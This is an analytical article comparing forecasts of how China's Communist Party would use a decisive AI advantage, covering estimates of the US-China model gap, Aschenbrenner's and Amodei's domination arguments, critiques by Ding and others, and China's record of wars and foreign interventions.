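# How the Chinese Communist Party Would Use a Decisive AI Advantage: The Competing Predictions

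## What is being predicted, and under what conditions

Forecasts of how the Chinese Communist Party (the CCP, or simply the Party), which governs China, would use a decisive AI advantage are conditional. They concern what the Party would do if its artificial intelligence gave it power that no rival could resist. No state has such power today, and at the end of 2026 American companies lead in AI. People already rely on these forecasts, chiefly in arguments over whether the United States should keep advanced chips from China and whether American companies can safely slow down. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger" for the world, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Mint (2026). Two days later a spokesman for China's foreign ministry dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering".

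Some writers expect permanent repression inside China and authoritarian rule abroad. Others expect a strong China that leaves other countries' governments alone. A third group reasons from the Party's wish to stay in power, and predicts that its conduct abroad would depend on what it saw as a threat to its rule.

### How large a lead

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He meant a level of technological and other advantages that would enable its holder to "achieve complete world domination". The definition covers only ability, so a state could hold such an advantage and use little of it. The competing forecasts are about how much of it the Party would use.

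*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI is supposed to confer this power. At some point AI systems take over AI research, so progress no longer depends on human experts. From then on the leader's systems improve faster than anyone else's, and even a small head start keeps growing. The leader uses these systems to develop cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, missile defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence, swarms of autonomous drones, and factories that run themselves. It can then disarm its rivals with little loss to itself and forbid them to rebuild.

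Many experts reject this chain. Amadori and colleagues describe one camp that expects AI to take over much human work without producing a weapon that lets one state prevail over all others. Another camp thinks superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) may come soon, but expects humans to lose control of it. If either camp is right, the Party never gets the choice that the forecasts describe. The question also assumes that the Party holds together, and Amadori and colleagues doubt that the winner of an AI race could count on stability at home.

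Writers on the subject often treat three different situations as one. Under parity, China's AI roughly matches America's, and each country can still hurt the other badly enough to deter it. Under a long lead, China is well ahead, but its rivals can still punish it severely for what it does. Under a decisive strategic advantage, China's rivals have lost the means to resist.

The middle case usually gets too little attention. Mateusz, writing in 2025 for the research group Convergence Analysis, describes it with the United States as the leader. The United States might be able to win a war against the whole BRICS group, which includes China, but only with sizable losses, or it might bargain from strength without being able to dictate terms. He adds that superiority often falls well short of control, and he counts Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as American failures against much weaker opponents.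 That is too sweeping for Iraq, where the 2003 invasion removed the government, though the occupation that followed is good evidence that toppling rulers is easier than directing their successors.

Mateusz requires a large lead before he considers an advantage decisive, partly because he asks whether the United States could impose its values without causing morally unacceptable harm. A government willing to inflict more suffering could succeed with a smaller lead. The lead required therefore depends on the character of the government that holds it, and the forecasters disagree about the Party's character.

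A prediction for one of these cases may not hold for another. Suppose an analyst correctly predicts that China will not attack Taiwan while its AI only equals America's. The Party may have no wish to fight, or it may fear the American navy. A decisive advantage would remove only the fear, so the correct prediction would be little help in predicting what the Party would do next. An analyst could also wrongly expect the Party to act in one case because it would act in another. A Party that expected to lose a two-year lead would have a reason to act before its rivals caught up, but it could wait if nobody could erode its advantage.

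### Four uses of the power

Four possible uses cover most of what the forecasters discuss, and they serve as the grid for everything that follows:

- **Control at home.** The Party could use AI for surveillance, censorship and policing, perhaps to the point of entrenchment, a condition in which neither the people, the elite nor outsiders can remove or reform a government.
- **Territorial claims.** It could settle by force or pressure its claim to Taiwan, a self-governing democracy that the People's Republic has never ruled, and its disputes with neighbours over islands and waters in the South China Sea and the East China Sea.
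- **Other governments.** It could replace rulers abroad, or leave them in office and direct their policies.
- **The long-run future.** It could prevent any later rival from arising and decide which institutions and values endure. Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world order of this kind, in which a single agency at the top can block every threat to its own supremacy.

These uses require very different amounts of power. Control at home requires no lead over the United States. Anthropic says that the Party already uses AI to censor speech and repress dissidents, and does so with models that trail the American ones. A long lead would make the territorial claims easier to press, since their success depends on whether outsiders would fight for places close to China's coast. Directing many governments against their will would be much harder, as the American wars suggest, and determining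 the long-run future requires a decisive advantage almost by definition.

Those who foresee authoritarian rule abroad expect the Party to pursue all four. Those who foresee a restrained China can accept that it would tighten control at home and press its claim to Taiwan, but deny that it would try to run other countries. The forecast based on the Party's drive to survive is harder to classify, because keeping control at home can involve acting abroad. One way governments do this is transnational repression, the coercion of critics and exiles living in other countries. If the Party forced foreign governments to silence its exiles, it would be directing those governments, whatever its motive.

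### How the Party rules

The Party has governed mainland China since 1949 and has about 100 million members. Ministries, courts and provincial governments answer to Party committees, and a 2018 amendment wrote the Party's leadership into the first article of the constitution. Every five years, a congress of some two thousand delegates elects a Central Committee of about two hundred full members. The Central Committee then approves a Politburo of roughly two dozen members and its Standing Committee, which settles the most important questions. In practice, senior leaders agree on the names beforehand. The Standing Committee chosen in 2022 consisted of seven men, led by Xi Jinping.

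Xi has led the Party as general secretary since 2012 and has been president, the head of state, since 2013. He also commands the armed forces as chairman of the Central Military Commission. The presidency is the least powerful of the three posts, but it was the only one with a formal limit of two terms, which the national legislature abolished in 2018. Xi began a third term as general secretary in 2022 without designating a successor. Forecasts about the Party in the next few years therefore depend largely on Xi, who was born in 1953, while forecasts for 2040 probably concern leaders nobody can yet name.

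The People's Liberation Army (PLA) belongs to the Party rather than to the state, and political officers serve alongside its commanders. The Party's Central Military Commission commands both the PLA and the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force that deals with internal unrest. Another Party body, the Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission, oversees the police, the Ministry of State Security, the prosecutors and the courts. No court or legislature has the standing to overrule the leadership on how it uses these forces.

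The Party has looser control over AI companies. Private firms drive most of the growth in China's AI sector, according to *Full Stack* (2025), an analysis of Chinese industrial policy by the American research institute RAND. The law still gives the Party strong powers over them. Companies must allow Party members to organise cells on their premises. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work. Regulations of 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and according to Mint, such rules produce chatbots that echo the Party's positions. Beijing does not direct these companies' daily research, but it would have ample legal grounds to take charge of a system it recognised as decisive. It also regards AI as a possible danger to itself. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, listed threats to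 Communist Party rule among the technology's risks. Scholars call this concern regime security, the protection of the Party's monopoly on power against domestic or foreign threats.

### Where the debate came from

Bostrom wrote in 2014 about any project that might build superintelligence first, whether a company or a state. According to Mateusz, the argument became prominent as a contest between the United States and China only in 2024, through the essays *Situational Awareness*, by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, and *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Amodei. Both urged the United States and its allies to secure the lead. Late that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform most human tasks. The journalist Garrison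 Lovely replied that the commission had cited no evidence that China's government was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race would increase the risk of war between the great powers, loss of control over AI, and a dangerous concentration of power within the winning country.

Mateusz separates four claims that advocates of racing tend to assert as one. The first is that AI could, in principle, give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage. The second is that, other things being equal, it would be good for the United States to get that advantage first. The other two are practical claims that the United States can get there soon enough to justify the investment and that trying is its best course even after China reacts. A person can accept the first claim and reject the rest; someone might, for example, think such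 an advantage quite possible but dread it in any government's hands. The second claim compares two governments, so evidence that the Party would abuse the power has to be weighed against what Washington would do with it.

Even if a decisive AI advantage is possible, the Party may not be seeking one. In early 2025, Mateusz found no clear statement from the Party about whether it was, and judged that it treated AI as one priority among many and cared mostly about particular applications. RAND reached a similar view that June. It found that Beijing wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, but that Chinese officials talked about industry and economic growth, while American officials talked about a race to AGI. This has since changed somewhat. According to Mint, a top Chinese official in September 2026 called AI the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States, and several Chinese companies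 now name AGI as their goal. Even so, winning that rivalry is a much smaller ambition than dominating the world.

### The race in late 2026

Most estimates put the best Chinese models between six and nine months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into a single capability index, found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to December 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, examined DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives a later figure of six and a half months. In late November, Ahmed (2026),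 in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, projected that the gap could reach nine months, citing export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a rival model's outputs.

Other observers see almost no gap. In April, Stanford University's AI Index reported that the gap had "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7 per cent ahead (Business Today, 2026). In October, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst put the difference at 3 per cent, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year (*US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, The Business Times, 2026).

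Much of the conflict comes from the unit of measurement. The Bloomberg figure compares scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on one benchmark. Near the top of a scale, a few points can represent months of work, and only three of the 15 best models on that benchmark were Chinese. The choice of test also matters. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, beat the leading American models in a ranking of front-end coding, the work of building what users see on a web page. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took its headline from that result. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), based on tests by the British and American governments, then rated the model significantly below the most recent frontier models on cyber tasks. The cyber result counts for more here because skill at breaking into computer systems bears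 more closely on strategic power than skill at web design.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that DeepSeek's own technical report claimed better results for V4 than CAISI found. American testers might favor American companies, but researchers in Chinese laboratories also told the Wall Street Journal that they trail by months or more, and they have little reason to understate their work.

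China's shortage of chips makes its gap with the United States hard to close. 80,000 Hours puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, concludes that none of the advantages commentators usually credit to China, such as abundant electricity, engineering talent and data, makes up for the shortage. RAND, however, expected China to remain at least a close second.

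To gain a decisive advantage, China would therefore have to overtake the United States. American companies might slow down enough to lose their lead while Chinese companies did not, which is the case that worries Amodei. China might obtain far more computing power. Or a Chinese company might be the first to build AI that improves itself. Tang Jie, co-founder of the Chinese company Z.AI, told employees in July 2026 that the firm would spend two years on that goal. It is unknown how large a lead would then be decisive. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough, and none of them had a clear answer. Aschenbrenner thought that a few months might suffice if AI research began to accelerate itself, and on present estimates the United States would hold that lead.

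## The forecast of permanent repression at home and authoritarian rule abroad

The darkest forecast is that the Party would use a decisive AI advantage to make its rule over China permanent, and would then impose its will on the rest of the world. The best-known proponents of this forecast are Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei. Both come from the American AI industry, and they argue mainly from what AI will make possible and less from what the Party wants.

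### Aschenbrenner on military power

Aschenbrenner makes the case in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He starts by arguing that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than any human one, working day and night. If a government set them to work on weapons, they could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that speed, a twentieth-century army would go from horses and trenches to modern tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and to stealth aircraft and precision weapons a couple of years after that. A rival that started two years late would always face weapons a generation newer than its own.

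Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate how much such a gap matters. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, at least as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and ample time to dig in. The coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, with guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, and better sensors and tank sights. It won the ground war in 100 hours. Aschenbrenner puts coalition losses at 292 dead and 31 tanks, and Iraqi losses at 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

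The Gulf War is good evidence that a technological gap can decide a battle, but weaker evidence that the winner can govern the loser, because the coalition left Saddam Hussein in power and he stayed for another 12 years. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons.

On nuclear weapons, Aschenbrenner expects better sensors to find even the quietest submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones to sabotage missiles in their launchers, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every missile that remains. As an early example of such defences, he cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which the defenders reportedly stopped 99 per cent of some 300 missiles. That was a success against conventional warheads, but if the warheads had been nuclear, the three missiles that got through could have destroyed three cities. A disarming strike would therefore require a much higher interception rate. He admits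 that nobody knows the limits of science or how much practical frictions would slow these developments.

Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might mutiny, and on a population that might rebel. Aschenbrenner thinks a dictator could remove nearly every historical threat to his rule with robotic forces programmed to obey him alone and AI that checks every citizen for disloyalty. Whether machines could replace the people who carry out repression is disputed. Aschenbrenner objects to such a regime because he wants societies to remain able to discover their mistakes and change course. He says he does not know what the right values are, so his objection does not depend on American values being right.

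He is more cautious than his title suggests about whether the Party would use its power against other countries. "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP and their authoritarian allies," he writes, and he allows that a Party with superintelligence might behave responsibly abroad. He then lists reasons to doubt it, most of which concern people the Party already governs: its reverence for Mao Zedong, the mass detention of Uyghurs, the suppression of Hong Kong, surveillance, censorship, and Xi Jinping's indefinite rule. Three concern the outside world: police in China bring in the families of people who protest overseas, the Party threatens to take Taiwan by force, and it wants a world order centred on China.

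The Party regards Taiwan as Chinese territory, so an invasion would not show what it intended for countries it does not claim. A world order centred on China is more relevant to that question, but this could mean anything from diplomatic deference to direct control, and Aschenbrenner does not say which he expects.

### Amodei on the tools of autocracy

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a vast number of AI systems that each match the best human experts. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he expected such systems within a year or two. He worries that an autocratic government could use them in four ways.

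The party could build autonomous weapons. Amodei imagines millions or billions of armed drones, each steered by its own AI and all coordinated by a stronger one, which could defeat any army and follow every citizen. The party could break into almost any computer system and read the world's electronic communications to list everyone who disagrees with it, including people who have never said so. It could give people AI companions that get to know them over years and persuade most of them to adopt any ideology. It could also ask the AI for strategic advice. Amodei calls this a "virtual Bismarck", after the nineteenth-century Prussian statesman, and expects it to make the other three tools work better.

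Amodei suggests that a government might take over other countries with surveillance and propaganda alone, so that the victims never reach a clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense. This would avoid the difficulty that the Gulf War leaves open, because a government that could shape opinion and watch every opponent in another country would not need to occupy it. He gives no example of a government that has lost control of its country in this way.

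Amodei ranks possible abusers of AI by their access to it, their existing political power, and their history of repression. The Party comes first because it combines all three. China is second to the United States in AI and is the country most likely to overtake it, its government is autocratic, and it already runs a high-tech surveillance state. North Korea is more repressive but has no significant AI industry. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second, undemocratic countries with large data centres third, and AI companies, including his own, fourth. He thinks an AI-enabled totalitarian state may be the default outcome within China.

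Amodei also answers people who expect defences to keep pace with these tools. Drones can fight drones, and better security can stop better hacking, but only if the defender's AI is about as good as the attacker's. He fears that the leader may pull away, because each generation of AI helps to build the next. Even if several powers stayed level, he expects that each could still repress its own population, as the three superstates do in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The Party would then control China permanently but no other country. Amodei thinks this is worth preventing, so his case for keeping ahead of China does not depend on the prediction that the Party would rule the world.

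Later in 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a country with 100 million AI geniuses could assign ten million each to strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, and other work. Against an opponent three years behind in AI, its forces could resemble Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. Aschenbrenner had equated a lead of one to three years with a gap of 20 to 30 years in ordinary military technology, while Amodei's comparison equates three years with several centuries. Neither shows how he arrived at his figure, and the difference between them suggests how speculative such conversions are.

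### Anthropic's picture of 2028

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) gives the fullest description of a world in which China catches up. It contrasts two futures. In the first, the United States tightens its export controls, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the second, the United States does not close the gaps in its controls, and Chinese companies stay close behind by smuggling chips, renting computing power abroad, and training their models on the outputs of American ones.

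Chinese models in this second scenario are "only a few months behind" the American ones. Beijing makes up for this by adopting AI faster throughout the economy and the armed forces, which shifts the balance of power in its favour. Hackers working for the People's Liberation Army gain access to more critical infrastructure in the United States and most other countries, and could disrupt essential services. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres around the world, particularly in poorer countries, where they offer cheap, second-tier models. The Party gains "significant influence" over those markets. In the paper's introduction, Anthropic adds that Chinese companies might overtake the American ones, that authoritarian governments would shape the rules for AI, and that the best models would make large-scale automated repression possible.

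In this scenario, China is at or near parity with the United States. Its spies and hackers are more dangerous, and it has more customers and more say over technical standards, but nobody has lost the means to resist it. It does not conquer any country or replace any foreign government. Anthropic also objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line where one side conclusively wins, and describes an unending contest for advantage instead. That view is hard to reconcile with a decisive strategic advantage, which would be such a finish line. The paper therefore gives a reason to worry about a strong China, but it offers little help in predicting what China would do if no one could challenge it.

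Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends. It asks the US government to restrict Chinese companies' access to chips, punish them for training on American models, and promote American AI abroad. These measures would hinder competitors that sell similar products more cheaply. According to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), China's commerce ministry accuses the United States of trying to monopolize the AI industry, and the state-run newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook".

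Many American technology executives have used the Chinese threat in their lobbying. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a campaign of newspaper advertisements and industry papers, and quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who, in an essay against safety regulation, called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. Amodei cites the same threat but wants mandatory safety testing, which Anthropic would also have to undergo. A financial motive is a reason to rely more on claims that outsiders have checked, such as the government's measurements of how far Chinese models trail, than on claims that only the companies make, though it does not make the forecast false.

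Research institutes that don't sell AI models have also studied the possibility of a Chinese lead, and they describe it more cautiously. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) introduces eight scenarios for how AGI might change the world order. RAND calls the effects it considered "perhaps unlikely but significant." It offers the scenarios to stimulate policymakers' thinking and does not claim that any of them is probable.

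CNAS (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, advises the US government to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China builds it first. It also recommends that officials use a scenario exercise to rehearse when and how the United States might intervene to prevent a Chinese AGI. Plans to steal AGI from China make sense only if the United States could still act effectively after losing the race. CNAS is therefore preparing for a China with a long lead, whereas Aschenbrenner fears a China that no other country could challenge.

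### The argument step by step

Aschenbrenner and Amodei differ in emphasis, but their arguments share a structure:

1. AI systems will soon do scientific and engineering work better than people can, including the work of improving AI.
2. Each generation of AI helps to build the next, so the country in front pulls further ahead.
3. A lead of a few years, or perhaps of months, gives that country weapons against which others have no defence, even a nuclear one.
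4. China could be the country in front, and the Party could take control of the technology.
5. The Party would use it to make its rule at home permanent.
6. The Party would also use it to dominate other countries.

The first four premises concern ability. The fourth looks weaker than it did when Aschenbrenner wrote. He expected electricity supply, which China can expand faster than the United States, to limit the largest AI projects more than chips would. Two years later, the shortage of chips is the main constraint on Chinese companies. He also thought American laboratories were so poorly guarded that Chinese spies could steal the key algorithms, or even a finished model. Theft would make up for part of the chip shortage, although China would still need chips to run what it stole.

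The fifth premise extends the Party's current use of AI for censorship and policing. Nobody has suggested why better AI would lead it to do less of either. Permanence is a stronger claim, since it requires that no coup, revolt or split in the leadership could ever succeed, but the prediction that repression would increase is hard to dispute.

The argument's sixth premise moves from repression at home to domination abroad, and it needs a different kind of evidence. Aschenbrenner supports it with the general history of dictators and by saying that anyone would find it hard to resist "the terrible temptation to use this power". If anyone would, the temptation is as much a reason to fear an American president as a Chinese one. Amodei usually writes about ability, describing what countries "could" do to one another. In his later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which Bauschard (2026)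 quotes in *The Race to What?*, he again makes a claim about ability, warning that projects linked to the Party "will be in a position to militarily dominate democracies".

Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, calls this an incomplete argument: China is authoritarian, China might lead in AI, therefore China could dominate the world. He asks what China would lead in, by how much, and for how long. He also says Amodei contradicts himself in his essay by warning that advanced AI may escape human control while treating Chinese AI as obedient to the Party. This second criticism is too harsh, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that the Chinese projects will run the risk of losing control, and that they could dominate democracies "even if they avoid those risks".

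On one reading, Amodei does not need the sixth premise to be likely. He grants that nuclear weapons might still deter an attacker with powerful AI, but thinks the stakes are too high to take the chance. The same reasoning applies to the Party's intentions. Even a small chance of a worldwide dictatorship that nobody can ever remove justifies substantial precautions. That is a reasonable argument for keeping China from gaining a decisive advantage, but a person can accept it and still think the Party would probably leave other countries alone.

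### How fast AI changes military power

Anthropic claims that when a new model can choose targets, find software flaws or coordinate drone swarms, the government that controls it can deploy it "in weeks, not years". About two weeks after Anthropic's paper appeared, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticized this claim in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI.

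Ding has studied how general-purpose technologies, which have uses throughout an economy, spread after their invention, and in more than ten cases he found that the process was slow. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and its main effects came through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular new weapons. He adds that Anthropic bases its "weeks" figure on a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where armies have shortened the cycle of developing and testing weapons. He also says there is much evidence that people have exaggerated AI's role in drones there.

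He also doubts that China would put AI to use faster than the United States, as Anthropic's second scenario requires. Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate, despite having strong domestic suppliers. By his measure, China also lags well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff efficiently between its military and civilian industries. The Party could therefore have the best models in the world and still be slow to turn them into military power.

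The usual reply is that self-improving AI may break the historical pattern. A reader who made this point beneath Ding's article complained that he had all but ignored the possibility, which is a little unfair because Ding does discuss it. He cites an experiment in which three OpenAI engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and they had to switch from writing code to designing tasks for the AI and checking the results. Ding argues that if a team of three had to reorganise this much, an entire military will need far more time.

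Later events have strengthened the reply. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He runs one of the companies involved and can see the evidence directly, though he also has an interest in how outsiders judge its progress. Ding had accused him of moving the date for transformative AI from 2026 or 2027 to 2028. That accusation is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic wrote that it expected such systems to have arrived by 2028, which is consistent with their arriving in 2027.

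Faster invention would not by itself eliminate the decades of delay Ding describes, however, because most of that time goes to adoption. Armies have to retrain people, rewrite doctrine, and build factories and supply lines for new equipment. Self-improving AI shortens this work only if it can do the work itself. Aschenbrenner assumes that it will, since he expects robots to build more robot factories without human labour. The engineers in Ding's example were supervising an AI that could not yet manage alone, so their experience is better evidence about mid-2020s AI than about superintelligence. The disagreement is mainly about how much of the adoption work people would still have to do, which nobody can currently measure.

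The answer probably differs by weapon. Software needs no factory, so a military could use a model that finds flaws in computer systems as soon as it had the chips to run it. A drone swarm would take longer because, as Bauschard points out, somebody has to find the minerals, make the components, train the engineers and move the finished equipment to the battlefield. A timeline of "weeks" is therefore plausible for cyberattacks but much less so for an army of machines.

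Being first may not be decisive even in cyberattacks. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had been the first to build a model like its own Claude Mythos Preview, which finds and combines software flaws without human help, the Party could have used that model to get deeper into American infrastructure. Ding sees some validity in this, because Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might oblige companies to share such a model with the state, although he finds the rules ambiguous. He is not convinced that AI will help attackers more than defenders. When Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tried Mythos Preview, it fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025, and Ding notes that many of its systems turned out to be fairly well protected already. But Mozilla had the model before any attacker did, and in Anthropic's scenario the attacker would have it first.

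The speed of adoption determines whether a lead in AI can become a decisive advantage. Suppose turning a better model into better armed forces takes ten years. A country two years behind in AI would then have most of a decade to catch up before it faced the new weapons, unless the leader's advantage kept growing. The third premise therefore depends on both quick adoption and the runaway growth described in the second. In the RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) consider the belief in an overwhelming first-mover advantage dangerous in itself, because it drives countries into an all-out race. They recommend making the American AI industry more resilient, on the model of the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War.

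### From repression at home to rule abroad

Anthropic expects a Chinese lead to strengthen repression around the world, partly because China sells surveillance technology to other autocracies. Ding thinks this repeats, in reverse, the mistake of American officials who expected the internet to spread democracy. The internet did not liberate China, Russia or Iran. He quotes the internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who argue that a more state-controlled internet is just as unlikely to increase digital repression in countries whose governments have not already embraced authoritarianism. Users can also change the technology they import. The American company Perplexity retrained the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to remove its censorship and offered that version to its customers.

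This is a good objection to the idea that China could turn democracies authoritarian by selling them AI. It does not refute Anthropic's narrower claim that Chinese technology helps existing autocrats stifle dissent. It also has little bearing on Aschenbrenner's forecast, in which the Party does not rely on exports to change other countries' politics because it has irresistible weapons and could tell their governments what to do.

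Another objection, aimed at the sixth premise, is that a government can be authoritarian toward its own people without threatening anyone else. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls Amodei's reasoning strange for this reason. He justifies helping the American government develop weapons by pointing out that China is an autocracy with a surveillance state, yet he concedes that "the Chinese people themselves" are the most likely to suffer from the Party's use of AI.

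The concession does not contradict his forecast, since the Party could harm its own citizens first and other people later. Amodei also has a partial answer, which is that the tools of repression would work abroad too. The drones that follow citizens could defeat a foreign army, and an AI that reads one country's private messages could read another's. A Party that built these tools to control China would have much of what it needed to control other countries, whether or not it had planned to. That would make domination abroad easier, but again it shows only what the Party could do.

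A better link between the two is the absence of domestic restraint. In a democracy, voters, courts, legislators and a free press can oppose a war, and soldiers can refuse unlawful orders. Aschenbrenner's dictator faces none of these obstacles once machines have replaced his soldiers and police, so nobody at home could stop him if he wanted to dominate other countries. This is a serious reason to fear such power more in the Party's hands than in those of a government its citizens can remove. But it does not show whether the Party wants to govern foreigners. Answering that would require studying its aims and its conduct towards other states, which neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei does in any detail.

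## The forecast that a dominant China would not seek to rule others

Writers who expect restraint from a dominant China base their forecast on how China has treated other states and what its leaders say they want, evidence that Aschenbrenner and Amodei mostly leave out. Most of these writers are scholars of Chinese foreign policy who do not write about AI.

In *China Derangement Syndrome*, Arjun Panickssery applies their case to the AI race. He collects statements from people who want America to win it, including Amodei, Aschenbrenner, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Senator Ted Cruz, and complains that these people switch between three different fears. The first is that China might overthrow Western governments, perhaps while taking over the world. The second is that China might become so rich and admired that other countries would copy its system, as many now copy America's. The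 third is that the Party might become too strong to overthrow, whereas if America won the race, it could topple the Party and install a government it preferred.

Panickssery thinks most of these people mean the overthrow of Western governments, a fear he considers unfounded. He says China has never attacked a country it does not border or conspired to bring down a foreign government. It has one overseas base and one defence treaty, spends a smaller share of its national income on its armed forces than France does, promises never to use nuclear weapons first, and has made concessions in most of its border disputes. He also cites Henry Kissinger, who negotiated America's opening to Beijing in 1971. Kissinger called American exceptionalism missionary because Americans feel obliged to spread their values everywhere, and Chinese exceptionalism cultural because China's leaders do not claim that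 their institutions suit anyone else.

Countries could imitate China even if its power were not irresistible, and those that did so by choice could also stop. If the fear is instead that nobody could overthrow the Party, the case for racing rests on the assumption that the United States should disable and replace China's government once it has the means, and that losing the race would be bad because the Party could defend itself. Panickssery calls this position bellicose but accepts that a person could hold it. He objects to projecting the same aggression onto Beijing without evidence. Party leaders who thought Washington had such plans would also have a defensive reason to race.

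He is less fair to Amodei, whom he considers unusually direct about wanting to keep the Party vulnerable. The passage he quotes is about autocracies that become extremely difficult to "reform or overthrow", and it is mainly the Chinese people who would lose the chance to do either. Someone can fear permanent repression in China without wanting Americans to end it by force.

Panickssery also overlooks that China might direct a foreign government without toppling it, and he never mentions Taiwan. His factual claims are a useful starting point, but several are wrong.

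### China's wars

The People's Republic has fought six significant armed conflicts with other states:

| Years | Opponent | Cause | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–53 | American-led UN forces and South Korea | The UN forces were advancing through North Korea towards China | Armistice close to the old dividing line |
| 1962 | India | Disputed Himalayan border | China won in a month, withdrew in the east and kept Aksai Chin in the west |
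| 1969 | Soviet Union | Disputed border, including a river island | Months of clashes, then talks; the two sides settled the border decades later |
| 1974 | South Vietnam | Paracel Islands | China took the whole group |
| 1979 | Vietnam | Vietnam had invaded Cambodia and overthrown the Khmer Rouge, China's ally | China withdrew after a month, but border fighting continued through the 1980s |
| 1988 | Vietnam | Reefs in the Spratly Islands | 64 Vietnamese died, and China gained its first outposts there |

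China has not fought a war since, although a brawl on the Indian border in 2020 killed 20 Indian soldiers and at least four Chinese ones.

Panickssery's claim that China has never attacked a non-bordering country "in its entire history" is false. Around 1411 the Ming admiral Zheng He fought the king of Kotte, in Sri Lanka, and took him to China as a prisoner. The Mongol rulers of the Yuan dynasty, which Beijing counts as Chinese, sent fleets against Japan in 1274 and 1281 and against Java in 1293. The People's Republic has also attacked South Korea and South Vietnam, neither of which had a land border with China. Chinese troops captured Seoul in January 1951.

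The People's Republic has fought only near its own borders and coasts. This offers limited reassurance, because China has 14 neighbours on land and would gain new ones if it expanded.

The two largest wars, in Korea and Vietnam, were over who would hold power nearby, not over land. China entered Korea largely to keep an American ally off its border, and it invaded Vietnam to punish a government that had toppled a friendly one in Cambodia. China did not try to govern either country afterwards. Its soldiers left Vietnam within weeks, and the last of them left North Korea in 1958. This record fits a state that will use force to keep hostile governments away but does not want to run its neighbours.

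The claim about conspiracies is wrong too. Under Mao, China gave money, weapons and training to communist rebels in Burma, Malaya, Thailand and other countries, and a radio station on Chinese soil broadcast for the Malayan rebels until 1981. Panickssery's narrower claim that China has almost no history of backing palace coups is better supported. Kissinger's contrast likewise describes China after Mao better than China under him, when the Party tried to spread revolution abroad despite having much less power. Deng Xiaoping, who led China from the late 1970s, wound this down because he wanted trade and good relations with the governments the rebels were fighting. This change shows that the Party's outlook can shift within a generation, in either direction.

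### Bases, spending and nuclear weapons

China's only acknowledged overseas base is in Djibouti, and its only mutual-defence treaty is with North Korea. Chinese warships also make long stays at Ream, a Cambodian naval base that China paid to expand, but both governments deny that it is a Chinese base. Panickssery's figure of more than 700 American bases includes many small sites. Narrower definitions give far fewer, but the United States still has vastly more overseas bases than China.

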